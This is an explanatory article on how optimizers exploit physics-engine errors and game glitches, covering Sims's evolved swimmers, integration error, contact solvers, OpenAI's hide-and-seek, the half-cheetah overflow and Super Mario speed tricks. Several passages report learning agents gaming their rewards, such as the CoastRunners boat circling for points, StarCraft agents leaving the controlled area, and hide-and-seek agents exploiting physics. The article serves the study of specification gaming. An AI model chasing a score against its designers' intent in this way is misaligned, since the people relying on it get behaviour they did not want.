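# How optimizers discover and exploit unintended simulator mechanics in games and physics engines

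## How a simulator works and what counts as an unintended mechanic

In work published in 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to swim fast. Some early ones evolved to twitch small body parts, which let them move through the water at unrealistic speeds. Twitching worked because the simulator made a small numerical error at each update, and fast motion let the errors build up into what *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) calls "free energy".

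The program that moved the swimmers was a simulator, a program that computes how a world changes in response to actions. Video games are simulators, as are physics engines, which compute the motion of bodies under forces and contacts, and emulators, which imitate a game console so that its games run on another machine. A neural network trained to predict the next state of a world is also a simulator, known as a learned simulator or world model. Simulators are cheap and often run much faster than real time, so researchers use them to test far more behaviour than they could on physical equipment. Any process that searches a simulated world for higher-scoring behaviour is an optimizer, whether it is an algorithm or a crowd of players. Optimizers often find behaviour that the makers of the world never planned.

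### The update loop

A simulator advances its world in increments of simulated time called time steps. In a game, one step usually lasts one frame, about 16 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. *Game Loop*, a chapter of the textbook *Game Programming Patterns*, reduces a game to three calls that repeat while it runs, whether or not the player does anything: process input, update the world, and draw the picture. Programmers have good reason to keep the time step fixed. If it varied with the machine's speed, a bullet might take fifty updates to cross the screen on a fast computer and five on a slow one. Each update rounds its numbers slightly, so the two bullets would end up in different places.

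The physics happens inside the update. Take a ball that falls toward a floor. The program stores its height x and its velocity v, and in the simplest scheme, forward Euler integration, one time step of length h replaces them with

x′ = x + h·v
v′ = v + h·a

where a is the acceleration from gravity and any other force. CryEngine's *In Depth Simulation Description*, a manual page for a commercial game engine, gives the same order: positions change first, at the old velocities, and the velocities follow. A ball falling at 10 metres per second covers about 17 centimetres in a sixtieth of a second. If it starts the step 5 centimetres above the floor, it ends the step 12 centimetres under the surface. The engine therefore has to look for overlaps, measure how deep they go, and run a contact solver that changes the velocities and pushes the bodies apart. For fast objects CryEngine adds a check along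 the path of travel and stops them at the first contact.

MuJoCo's *Computation*, the mathematical chapter in the manual of a physics engine for robotics research, describes a different order. Each step begins with a list of the bodies in contact. The engine then computes the forces from the motors, after that the contact forces, and only at the end moves everything by one time step. The equation behind this is

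M·v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀ·f

Here M is the inertia of the robot's joints, v̇ is their acceleration, and c combines gravity with the forces that arise from rotation. On the other side, τ represents motors, springs and outside pushes, f is the contact forces, and Jᵀ converts f into its effect on the joints. The contact forces are hard to compute. With friction, the standard formulation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, so engines approximate. MuJoCo's developers describe their own contact model and the standard alternative as "different approximations to physical reality".

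After each step, the simulator outputs the new state. A game draws this state on the screen, while a training environment passes it to the learning program with a score. The simulator then starts the next step.

Simulators are usually deterministic, so the same starting state and inputs give the same result, and an optimizer can repeat a lucky accident. MuJoCo guarantees this only within one version and on one type of machine, and tiny differences grow quickly once bodies touch. The simulation loop also does very little to test whether a motion makes sense. MuJoCo resets the world when it finds invalid or enormous numbers, but an impossible motion with moderate numbers passes that check.

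### The optimizers

Evolutionary search works on a population. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) tested several hundred creatures at a task, kept the most successful, and copied, combined and randomly mutated their genes to make offspring for the next round. A formula called the fitness function reduced each test to a single number, which for swimmers was their speed through the water. Typically one creature in five survived a round, and a run of 50 to 100 rounds tested more than ten thousand bodies. The algorithm receives no information about why a creature scored well, so it selects creatures that gain speed from a numerical error in the same way as those with a good stroke.

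Reinforcement learning usually improves one agent by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action from what the agent observes, and receives numerical rewards. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe the aim as finding a policy that maximizes total reward over the long term. Training credits an action with the reward that comes after it, so an agent rewarded only at the very end of a task has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore add smaller rewards along the way or use a game's own score, and both are stand-ins for what they want.

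Human players such as speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible, search too. They share their discoveries, so the optimizer is the community more than any one member. Those who play in real time accept limits on their equipment. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Leaderboard Rules* permit emulators for some games but forbid slowed-down play, automatic button presses, savestates (snapshots of the game that a player can reload) and rerecording (going back to replace earlier inputs). Other players use these tools to build a tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS, which is a list of controller inputs put together frame by frame on an emulator. The site TASVideos, which publishes such runs, asks that a new one "should not be easily improvable". Players also choose what to optimize. TASVideos accepts runs that complete everything in a game and runs that complete as little as possible, and some players elsewhere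 compete to press one particular button as few times as they can.

In all these searches, the code determines what works. Dharna and colleagues write that a learning agent is "bound only by what is actually implemented". People are a partial exception because they have a fair idea of what the designer intended. Most players respect that intent out of common sense, and speedrunners can agree to respect it, as they do in "glitchless" runs, but this is a rule the players add. Where speedrunners allow a trick, they value it by the number of frames it saves, whether or not the designer intended it.

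### A flawed score or a flawed world

When an optimizer produces a result its owner did not want, the flaw may be in the score or in the simulated world. The best-known example of a flawed score comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the goal of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI assumed that the score would still reflect the race and trained a reinforcement learning agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit, and it drove in a large circle there, timing its turns to hit them just as they came back. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

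The lagoon circuit in CoastRunners is an unplanned use: a mechanic that works as designed, put to an end the designer did not foresee. It took no bug, because somebody had programmed the targets to reappear. With Sims's swimmers, the score measured what Sims wanted, which was speed, but the simulator made an error in the motion that produced it. A good way to tell such cases apart is to imagine correcting the simulator's arithmetic. In the swimmers' world, twitching would no longer earn a high score, even with the scoring unchanged, whereas no such correction in CoastRunners would send the boat back to the race.

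Dharna and colleagues divide their own collection of cases along the same line, but they call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". It is fuzzy because whether a reward is a good one depends on the world in which the agent collects it. In CoastRunners, the same score might well have produced a boat that raced if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon.

Whether an exploit is labelled a flawed reward or a weakness of the environment can depend on how it is repaired. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a benchmark in which each learning agent commands one unit in a small battle. Its designers at first rewarded any damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that regrow. This reward was clearly flawed, because the agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could shoot them down again. In other early experiments, the agents ran out of the area where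 the training software controlled them, and the fairly competent computer player built into StarCraft II took over the fighting. The designers changed the boundary to prevent this, so Dharna and colleagues count it as a weakness of the environment. They add that if the designers had penalized the agents instead, the same behaviour would have counted as a flawed reward.

Lehman and colleagues describe a case with no border between the simulated world and the score, because one model served as both. The computer scientist William Punch used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with a physicists' model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms on the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model did not cover that case. Both questions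 were reasonable, given the model's two roles. The physicists patched the model, the search produced a result that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

### Unplanned by the designer or false to the original

A behaviour that comes from the simulated world rather than from a badly chosen score can be wrong by two standards. It is an unintended mechanic if the simulator's code produces it and the designer did not plan it. It is a simulator error if the simulator does something that the system it represents would not do. Identifying an unintended mechanic requires knowing what the designer planned, and identifying an error requires comparing the simulator with that system.

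Many games don't simulate anything real. In one level of Super Mario 64, according to Kotaku, players can trap Mario in a position where he gains speed without moving, and after 12 hours he has enough speed to get up particular slopes and reach a star. Nintendo almost certainly didn't plan this, so it is an unintended mechanic, which players call a glitch. But there is no real Mario to compare the program with, so on the console Nintendo wrote the game for, whatever the code does is what happens in the game's world.

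When the same game runs on an emulator, its behavior can be compared with that of the original console. TASVideos allows glitches in the game itself, including ones that the publisher removed from later versions, but forbids techniques that work only because of a fault in the emulation. If a published run contains a known emulator bug, a slower run that avoids the bug replaces it.

A single behaviour can fail both standards. Nintendo rereleased Super Mario 64 for the Wii, where it runs on an emulator, the Wii Virtual Console. In the level Bowser in the Fire Sea, some platforms bob up and down in lava. *Wii VC Round-to-Zero*, an article on the players' wiki Ukikipedia, gives the code that moves them. Every frame, the program subtracts 0.58 times the sine of a steadily growing angle from the platform's height. The programmers wrote 0.58 in double precision, apparently by accident, so the machine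 calculates with extra digits and has to round the result before storing it. The Nintendo 64 rounds to the nearest number it can store, so the small errors balance out over a cycle and the platform returns to its old height. The Wii Virtual Console in effect cuts off the extra digits, which always moves a number toward zero. Because these platforms start at a height of −3065, this rounding moves them up.

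They rise only about 13 units an hour at first. Storable numbers at that height are 1/4096 of a unit apart, and cutting off digits raises a platform by about half that distance per frame on average, at 30 frames a second. The rate halves when the platform passes −2048, and again at −1024 and at each further power of two. A player known as xAndru! noticed the drift in May 2018 after leaving a Wii on overnight. The drift interested people who attempt the A Button Challenge, in which players try to get through the game with as few presses of the jump button as possible, because a pole in this level seemed to require a press. After about three days the platform is high enough to let Mario skip the pole. Kotaku covered one attempt in which the player waited for days and then missed the landing. According to Ukikipedia, Emilia Blue succeeded on a real Wii on June 20, 2018.

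No one at Nintendo seems to have planned the drift, which is an error relative to the Nintendo 64 but correct behavior for the Wii. Dolphin, an emulator that imitates the Wii on a personal computer, was therefore inaccurate because it lacked the glitch. A player filed the bug report *Rounding differences in SM64 (VC) (JIT bug)* after trying to build a TAS of the trick and finding that the platforms stayed where they were in Dolphin. The developers had used a simpler rounding formula because they believed no game would rely on the difference. They replaced it with one that a colleague had verified on Wii hardware, and one of them closed the report by writing that "the bug now works in Dolphin".

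Simulator errors can also be deliberate. MuJoCo's developers chose a contact model in which bodies sink into each other a little, partly because it makes the contact forces easier to compute. They argue that this is often realistic, since engineers usually make the parts of a robot that touch things from soft material, but for two stiff steel parts the model can exaggerate how soft the contact is. A policy might gain an advantage from that exaggeration, which would concern an engineer who plans to run it on a real machine, even though the physics engine worked as its developers intended.

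## Errors of motion and contact in physics engines

At each time step, a physics engine moves bodies in short jumps instead of continuously and applies a simplified rule where they touch. Both approximations can give a body energy that it would not have in reality. Extra energy helps any agent scored on speed, height or distance, so optimizers tend to find the situations in which the engine creates it.

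### Energy from the time step

A weight on a frictionless spring shows how the error in motion arises. Let x be the weight's distance from its rest position, v its velocity, and ω its frequency in radians per second, so that a higher ω means a faster oscillation. The spring gives the weight an acceleration of −ω²x. Its energy per kilogram is

E = ½(v² + ω²x²)

In reality E stays constant, because the weight only trades speed for distance and back again. For this spring, forward Euler integration, also known as explicit Euler, gives

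x′ = x + h·v
v′ = v − h·ω²·x

The energy after one step is therefore

E′ = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²]

Multiplying out the squares produces a term −2hω²xv from the velocity and a term +2hω²xv from the position. These cancel, which leaves

E′ = (1 + ω²h²)·E

The factor is greater than 1 for every x and v, so the errors never balance out over a cycle, unlike the Nintendo 64's rounding errors. With ω = 10 per second and h = 0.01 seconds, ω²h² is 0.01 and each step adds 1 percent to the energy. After one second, or 100 steps, the weight has 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times its original energy, and after ten seconds about 21,000 times. The energy grows because the true motion follows a circle on a graph of v against ωx, but each Euler step follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle.

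The growth depends more strongly on the oscillation's frequency than on the size of the time step. In this example, halving the step reduces the growth over one second from a factor of 2.7 to about 1.65. Doubling the frequency instead raises it to about 50.

The semi-implicit Euler method makes one change. It updates the velocity first and then moves the body at the new velocity:

v′ = v − h·ω²·x
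x′ = x + h·v′

This scheme does not conserve E exactly, but it does conserve a close relative,

v² + ω²x² − hω²xv

whose last term is small when the step is short. In the example, the energy stays within about 5 percent of a fixed value however long the simulation runs. The change costs no extra computation, and Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, a survey of how robot simulators treat contact, use this scheme for their comparisons. It has a limit, though. If h is greater than 2/ω, the oscillation grows without bound here as well, so a stiff spring needs a short step.

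Engines differ in how much error they allow. Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015) compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*. All five handle contact with methods that rely on Euler steps, whose total error shrinks only in proportion to the step size h. To measure this error, they ran each engine with a step of 1/64 of a millisecond and used the result as that engine's reference. They then doubled the step repeatedly, up to 32 milliseconds, and measured how far short stretches of motion strayed from the reference. Shorter steps are more accurate but take more computing time, and training a policy can take billions of simulator steps, so there is constant pressure to use longer ones.

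The first version of Sims's simulator used a simple Euler method, which according to Lehman and colleagues worked well for typical motion. The spring example helps explain why it failed for his twitching swimmers. Suppose water drag removes energy at a rate of c per second. Under explicit Euler, the spring's energy grows if ω²h is greater than c and shrinks if it is less. With a step of h = 0.01 seconds and c = 1, a slow stroke at ω = 5 loses energy, as it should, because ω²h is only 0.25. For a twitch at ω = 20, ω²h is 4, and the error adds energy faster than drag removes it. These numbers are only an illustration, since Sims's creatures were jointed blocks with motors, not springs. But they fit what the creatures did, including their use of small body parts, which a joint can shake faster than large ones.

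### Missed collisions and correcting forces

A body moving at speed v covers a distance of vh in a time step of length h. If the engine checks for overlaps only at the end of each step, a small body can pass through any wall thinner than about vh. At 30 metres per second and 60 steps per second, the body moves 50 centimetres per step, so the engine has roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting it inside a wall 10 centimetres thick. In a deterministic simulator, the same start always gives the same result, so someone can shift the starting point by a few centimetres and make the body skip the wall every time.

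An engine could avoid the problem by calculating the exact moment of each impact and stopping there. Le Lidec and colleagues write that most modern robot simulators don't do this, because predicting the collisions is intractable in complex scenes.

To separate overlapping bodies, an engine has to choose a direction in which to push them. Engines commonly choose the shortest movement that would separate the two shapes. This pushes a body that has just entered a wall back the way it came, but if the body is already past the middle, the correction pushes it out the far side and so helps it pass through the wall.

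The push also brings energy with it. Suppose that the engine models the floor as a spring of stiffness k = 10,000 newtons per metre, and that a 1-kilogram body ends a step 2 centimetres below the surface. The compressed spring holds

½·k·d² = ½ × 10,000 × 0.02² = 2 joules

which is enough to raise the body by about 20 centimetres. A real body would have had to spend 2 joules pushing its way in. In the simulator, it may have covered those 2 centimetres within a single step, before the floor had applied any force.

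What happens next depends on the integration method. The table shows the same body landing at 2 metres per second, the speed it would reach in a fall of about 20 centimetres, with a time step of 10 milliseconds. It leaves out gravity, which matters little over such a short time. Depth is in centimetres below the surface, and a negative speed means the body is moving up.

| Time | Explicit Euler: depth, speed (m/s) | Semi-implicit Euler: depth, speed (m/s) |
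|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 cm, 2 | 0 cm, 2 |
| 10 ms | 2 cm, 2 | 2 cm, 2 |
| 20 ms | 4 cm, 0 | 2 cm, 0 |
| 30 ms | 4 cm, −4 | 0 cm, −2 |
| 40 ms | 0 cm, −8 | in the air |

Under the semi-implicit method, the body leaves at the speed it arrived. Under explicit Euler, it leaves four times as fast, with 16 times the energy, and rises more than 3 metres. This matches the spring formula. For this body and floor, ω is 100 per second, so ωh is 1 and the energy doubles at each of the four steps. The semi-implicit method can still add energy at a contact with other step lengths, because the exit speed then depends slightly on when within a step the body meets the floor.

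Several evolved creatures relied on forces of this kind. Sims also bred creatures to jump, and these creatures exploited an error in the code that detected and resolved collisions. If a creature struck two of its own body parts together at the corners in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. In real mechanics, the forces between two parts of one body cancel, so the body cannot lift itself without pushing on something else. Collisions between a creature's own parts are especially convenient for an optimizer to exploit, because the creature controls both parts and can make them collide at any time.

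Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, built from small cells, that changed the simulator's time step. To save computing time, the simulator adjusted the step to each robot's estimated stability. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and used a shorter step for them. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which lengthened the step. The lowest cells could then sink into the ground between updates before the engine detected the collision and pushed them back up. The upward force made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

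On a spring floor, a body sinks in one time step to a depth proportional to h, and the energy of the correction is proportional to the square of that depth. Doubling the time step therefore quadruples the energy, which is why long steps were so advantageous. Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contacts, raised the minimum robot size, and changed how the time step was calculated in order to reduce sinking. Only the last change corrects the rule that had let the optimizer control the time step.

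Optimizers can also exploit errors in commercial game engines. In the video game NERO, players train robots that evolve as they play, and put up walls to teach the robots to walk around them. During development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that let them climb the walls. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, which the NERO team had to work around.

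### Soft and hard contact

Le Lidec and colleagues name three laws that govern contact between rigid bodies. Under the Signorini condition, bodies cannot overlap, and the normal force, which acts at right angles to the surface, can push but not pull and drops to zero when the bodies separate. Coulomb's law limits friction to a fixed multiple of the normal force. Under the maximum dissipation principle, friction on a sliding body removes as much energy as it can, so it acts directly against the sliding.

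For two bodies in contact, the Signorini condition takes the form

0 ≤ λ ⟂ u ≥ 0

where λ is the push, u is the speed at which the bodies separate, and the sign ⟂ means that at least one of the two must be zero. This is awkward to compute. A body at rest on a floor has u = 0, and the condition then permits any push at all, so the engine has to work out the push from everything else in the scene. Sometimes there is no single answer. A rigid table on four legs can stand still with many different divisions of its weight among the legs, and the rigid laws do not select one.

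Soft contact relaxes the Signorini condition. As *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) notes, an engine can make any contact compliant by adding a term to it:

0 ≤ λ ⟂ u + Rλ ≥ 0

Here R is a positive number for the softness of the material. Two bodies that press on each other can now have u = −Rλ, so they approach slowly while the contact pushes them apart. Another term drives any existing overlap back toward zero. Together, the two terms act like a spring and damper between the bodies, and each leg of the table gets a definite share of the weight. MuJoCo uses soft contact and removes an overlap over several steps.

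PhysX, which many games and robot benchmarks use, treats contact as hard, with non-overlap as a strict constraint. Fixed time steps still produce overlaps, and the engine pushes the bodies apart within one step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. To clear an overlap of 2 centimetres in a step of 10 milliseconds, a body has to move at 2 metres per second. With a step of 4 milliseconds, it has to move at 5 metres per second and gains more than six times as much energy.

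A shorter step can therefore make a hard contact more violent, unless the overlap comes from motion, in which case its depth shrinks along with the step. Overlap can also occur because two objects start out in the same place, or because PhysX generates false contacts. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these false contacts throw objects out of their containers in some robot benchmarks.

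Zhou and colleagues also compared the two treatments by placing a simulated can in a basket in 300 positions that were likely to trigger a large overlap. With the benchmark's settings, PhysX threw the can out of place in 91 percent of them, at a typical speed of almost 9 metres per second. MuJoCo with its default settings did so in 5 percent. Much of this difference comes from how quickly the engine removes an overlap, which depends on its settings as well as its design. Shortening MuJoCo's correction time from 20 to 8 milliseconds raised the proportion thrown to 42 percent, and limiting PhysX to a separation speed of 0.1 metres per second reduced it to zero.

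Game engines also depart from the laws of motion. In a comparison of physics engines, Erez and colleagues, who have a stake in the result because they develop MuJoCo, write that makers of game engines give up accuracy to keep simulations stable. One method is artificial damping, which removes energy that a real system would keep. At the time, Havok and PhysX also ignored Coriolis forces, which arise from rotation, so a spinning object of irregular shape did not wobble as a real one would. This is acceptable in a game where debris only has to look plausible, but a robot learning to throw or catch such an object in simulation would train on incorrect motion.

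Some simulators also simplify friction by making it proportional to sliding speed, which is easier to calculate. Under Coulomb's law, friction can act on an object that isn't sliding, which is how a block stays put on a slope. In these simulators, no friction acts on an object at rest, so the block creeps downhill and an object in a robot's grip slowly slips. Simulators have generally had difficulty with grasping. In the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams controlled a humanoid robot simulated in ODE. Erez and colleagues describe the simulation as barely usable for at least six of the programme's nine months. Grasping with a complex hand remained a problem for even longer, although a physical robot can grasp with a very simple controller.

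An optimizer can exploit soft and hard contact in different ways. Soft contact lets an agent press into objects that should be solid, while hard contact can turn a small overlap into a burst of speed. Neither matches reality exactly, and Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which engines' results differ from one another and from recordings of real impacts.

### Hide-and-seek

In one hide-and-seek game, agents learned to exploit the contact solver, the model of their own bodies, and the lack of a boundary. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI built the game on the MuJoCo engine for *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers, in a space with random walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Each agent is a sphere that can, at every step, push itself in any horizontal direction, turn,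 grab an object in front of it, and lock that object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects. After that, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. The reward does not depend on boxes or ramps.

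The agents trained by playing against each other, so each improvement on one side gave the other side a new problem. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were moving boxes together into shelters and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers started dragging ramps to the shelters and jumping in. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building anything.

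After 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box across the floor to the shelter. Baker and colleagues, who called this box surfing, had expected the progression to end before it emerged. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted the hiding, the chasing and the forts, but not the surfing. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building the shelter.

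A person standing on a box cannot drag it along by pulling on it, because the feet push the box backward as hard as the hands pull it forward. In the game, the action for moving applies an outside force to the agent, whether or not the agent is on the ground. An agent that grabs the box beneath it and moves forward therefore takes the box with it, a behavior known as box surfing. MuJoCo simulated this correctly, since an outside force on the agent should accelerate both. The flaw was in how the environment represented walking. Letting agents push only while they touch the floor would have prevented box surfing, but a more exact contact solver or a shorter time step would not.

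Packt Hub, a technology site, reports that without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders also learned in rare cases to take a box and run with it endlessly. Baker and colleagues explain that the box shielded the hiders from view as they ran. The physics engine worked correctly in this case too, but the world had no edge. In the final version, an agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square receives −10, ten times as much as a team can gain by hiding. Hiders also learned to run away behind boxes in a simpler world with no walls and one hider against one seeker, and the sequence of strategies stopped there at its second stage.

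Other tricks did depend on the contact solver. Some hiders removed ramps from the play area instead of locking them, probably by pushing them through walls. Under soft contact, an agent that keeps pushing can press a ramp into a wall, and once the ramp is past the wall's middle, the solver's correction pushes it out the other side. Seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The force that launched them looks like the correcting force that drove Cheney's robots. OpenAI writes in its account of the project that agents "quite often" find unintended uses of an environment or its physics engine.

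### The half-cheetah

Errors in a physics engine can go unnoticed for years if no agent is good enough to reach them. The half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner in MuJoCo, has long been a standard test for learning algorithms. It is rewarded mainly for how fast it moves to the right. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) trained it with an algorithm that learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. The agent still gathered its data and earned its score in MuJoCo.

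Such algorithms have many settings, including how fast to learn and how many steps to plan ahead, and researchers usually choose them by hand. Zhang and colleagues let a program choose them. In one method they tried, many agents train side by side, and at regular intervals copies of the best agents replace the worst, with small changes to their settings.

Agents with well-chosen settings learned to run, but some also learned to roll along in continuous cartwheels. Agents with the best automatically chosen settings scored about ten times as much as those with hand-picked ones. In one search, the top five agents averaged around 50,000 points per episode. An episode has 1,000 steps and the reward is roughly the speed in metres per second, so this score corresponds to about 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour. Agents with tuned settings that ran as intended scored around 10,000.

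In some runs the cartwheeling cheetah moved so fast that the numbers overflowed. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the work, reproduces MuJoCo's warning that "the simulation is unstable", logged about 40 seconds into the simulated run because of an invalid or huge acceleration. The researchers stopped plotting a search once this error had ended training for a third of its agents.

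The cartwheel alone could be an unplanned use of sound physics, since nothing in the task forbids rolling and a sturdy body with strong motors might really roll faster than it can run. But sound physics cannot produce unlimited speed, and Zhang and colleagues call the overflow a bug in the half-cheetah environment that lets the forward speed rise to infinity. Integration error is a plausible contributor, because it grows with the speed of rotation and a cartwheel rotates the whole body, but the overflow alone is not enough to identify the cause.

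Lambert and colleagues explain that to discover the cartwheel, an agent had to stumble and flip over, then turn the fall into a roll. One variant of the search returned agents to an earlier saved version whenever their performance dropped sharply. When this variant tuned the planner's settings, its agents learned to run fast but never to roll, because the search kept undoing the falls.

MuJoCo's warning at least made the problem obvious. An engine without such a check can reward an overflow. In 1997, the software engineer Robert Feldt used evolution to design a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier deck. He expected a hard problem, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Numbers too large to store rolled over to zero in his simulator, so a controller that braked with enormous force sometimes registered as applying none. It then earned a perfect score for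 limiting the force on the aircraft and its pilot.

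## Glitches in game code, from wall clips to running the player's own program

Feldt's brake simulator failed because of an ordinary programming mistake, not because contact is hard to simulate. Game code contains many such mistakes, and speedrunners have spent decades cataloguing them. They tend to name a glitch after how it looks on screen, but a few types of coding error cause many of the famous ones.

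### Collision checks with gaps

Super Mario Bros. (1985) detects collisions with walls and floors by comparing a few points on Mario's body with a grid of tiles, each 16 pixels square. If a point at his feet lies just inside the top of a solid tile, the game stands him on that tile. This works for floors, but the game applies the same rule wherever two tiles meet in a wall. A player who jumps into a wall so that Mario's feet meet one of these joints can make him stand inside the wall for a moment and jump again. Speedrunners use this wall jump in the last level to reach a pipe that hangs in the air.

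Whether Mario gets into the wall depends on fractions of a pixel. The game draws him at whole pixels but stores his horizontal position in sixteenths of a pixel, and at a full run he moves 40 sixteenths, or 2.5 pixels, per frame. If a wall begins at pixel 160 and Mario's leading edge is at 157.5, the edge reaches 160.0 on the next frame, and the game stops him at the surface. From 157.0, which looks the same on the screen, the edge reaches 159.5 after one frame, still outside the wall, and 162.0 after two, which puts Mario two pixels inside. His height has fractions too, but the pseudocode in smbpedia's *movement* resets them to zero at the start of each jump. Identical jumps from the same floor therefore pass through identical heights, so a player can learn which jump brings Mario's feet to a joint.

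The flagpole glitch uses the same precision to shorten the end of a level. Normally Mario grabs a pole that stands on a block, slides down it as the flag comes down, and walks to a castle. If the player gets him into the block, he touches the pole from inside. According to TASVideos, the level then ends without the flag coming down, and the player gets only 100 points for the pole. Bouncing off an enemy into the block at the right height also skips the walk to the castle. The game moves on to the next level only at intervals of 21 frames (about 0.35 seconds), which runners call frame rules, and the glitch generally saves one.

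In Super Mario World (1990), on the later Super Nintendo console, the point that detects blocks beside Mario and the point that detects blocks above his head are 5 pixels apart, according to TASVideos. Part of every block can therefore touch his side but not his head. If he runs into that part and jumps against the block's lower left corner, the game pushes him by a pixel, which speedrunners use as a small boost.

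### A speed limit in one direction

Super Mario 64 (1996) stores Mario's speed as a single number in units per frame, positive when he moves forward and negative when he moves backward. Players discovered that a quick series of backward long jumps could accelerate him to enormous speeds. In a forum thread, Ready Steady Yeti wrote that they had searched everywhere for an explanation, and another player, MKDasher, posted the rules from the game's code.

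When a long jump begins, the game multiplies the speed by 1.5 and caps the result at 48, so a forward speed of 40 becomes 48 instead of 60. The game does not cap negative speeds this way.

The code for movement in the air does limit them. On each frame in the air, the game moves the speed 0.35 toward zero and then adds up to 1.5 in the direction the player pushes the stick. If the speed is then below −16, the game adds 2. With the stick held fully back, a speed of −20 changes to −19.65, then −21.15, and finally −19.15 within one frame. Ukikipedia's *Straining*, an article on movement in the air, calls this a soft cap on backward speed. On open ground, a long jump lasts for many frames and the drag removes the speed gained at the start of the jump, so repeated backward jumps don't build up speed, even over hours.

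Ukikipedia's *Speed* attributes the glitch to developers who forgot to cap negative speed. The air rule suggests a narrower oversight, because somebody did provide for backward speed but relied on Mario staying in the air long enough for the drag to work. On stairs, on some steep slopes and on rising lifts, the ground behind or below him catches him almost at once, and he can jump again. TASVideos gives the usual rate as 15 jumps per second. The first frame of a jump also counts as a frame in the air, so with the stick fully back each jump changes the speed v to

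v′ = 1.5·v + 0.85

for any v below about −10. From −16, the first three jumps give about −23, −34 and −50. After ten jumps the speed is about −826, and after fifteen, or one second, it is about −6,260. These figures leave out any loss on the ground between jumps. TASVideos puts the gain in practice at 45 to 50 percent per jump.

Because the growth is exponential, a small difference in initial speed soon becomes large. Suppose Mario's speed is −15.5 on the last frame before he lands. If the player holds the stick fully back, the speed passes −16, the game adds 2, and Mario lands at −14.65. If the player pushes the stick slightly less far, he can land at −15.99. The difference of 1.34 grows by half with every jump and reaches 77 after ten.

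Players use the speed to jump higher and to get through doors that should require a key or a certain number of stars. For one shortcut, a team making a TAS needed Mario to cross the full depth of the castle moat in a single frame. According to TASVideos, the team searched the castle grounds until they found a place where he could build up several thousand units of speed. The trick does not work in the Shindou version, a later Japanese edition of the game.

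### Positions cut to 16 bits

At even higher speeds, Mario can reach places where a different fault appears. The game stores his position as floating-point numbers, which can be very large. Before it looks for the floor below him, it converts them to 16-bit integers, which only range from −32,768 to 32,767. Super Mario 64 Source's *surface_collision.h File Reference*, documentation for source code that fans reconstructed from the game, includes a comment about this conversion in the functions that search for floors and ceilings. If a number doesn't fit, the conversion drops its higher bits, which has the same effect as adding or subtracting 65,536 until it fits.

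The same file sets the boundary of a level at 8,192 units from the centre. A position of 40,000 converts to 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536, which is outside the level, so the game finds no floor and does not let Mario go there. But a position of 66,536 converts to 1,000, so the game uses whatever floor the real level has at 1,000, and Mario can stand at 66,536 on a floor that the game does not draw. The same happens at 132,072 and every 65,536 units after that, along both horizontal axes. Players call these invisible copies parallel universes. According to Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe*, they contain no walls or objects unless something brings an object there, because the code for walls and objects uses the unconverted position.

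The space between the copies has no floor, so Mario has to jump over it within one update. The game does not move him the whole distance at once. Ukikipedia's *Movement steps*, which follows the reconstructed source, describes a loop that runs up to four times per frame. Each pass adds a quarter of the velocity to Mario's position and checks for surfaces. Suppose he is at 1,000 and has a speed of 65,536. The first quarter step would take him to 17,384, where there is no floor, and the game cancels the move. To find a floor at every check, each quarter step has to cover the full distance between copies, so the speed has to be about

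4 × 65,536 = 262,144 units per frame

Mario then passes through 66,536, 132,072 and 197,608 and ends the frame at 263,144. The floor search treats all four positions as 1,000.

The speed doesn't have to match this figure exactly, and players use the difference to steer. At 262,544, each quarter step is 65,636 units, so Mario shifts by 100 units relative to the level at each step. If he starts at 1,000, he ends the frame four copies away, at the position that corresponds to 1,400. If he then returns to the real level by exactly four copies, he has crossed 400 units of it without hitting the walls in between. If a later quarter step lands where there is no floor, however, the game keeps the steps already made. This can leave Mario stranded one, two or three copies away, because his speed moves him four copies at a time.

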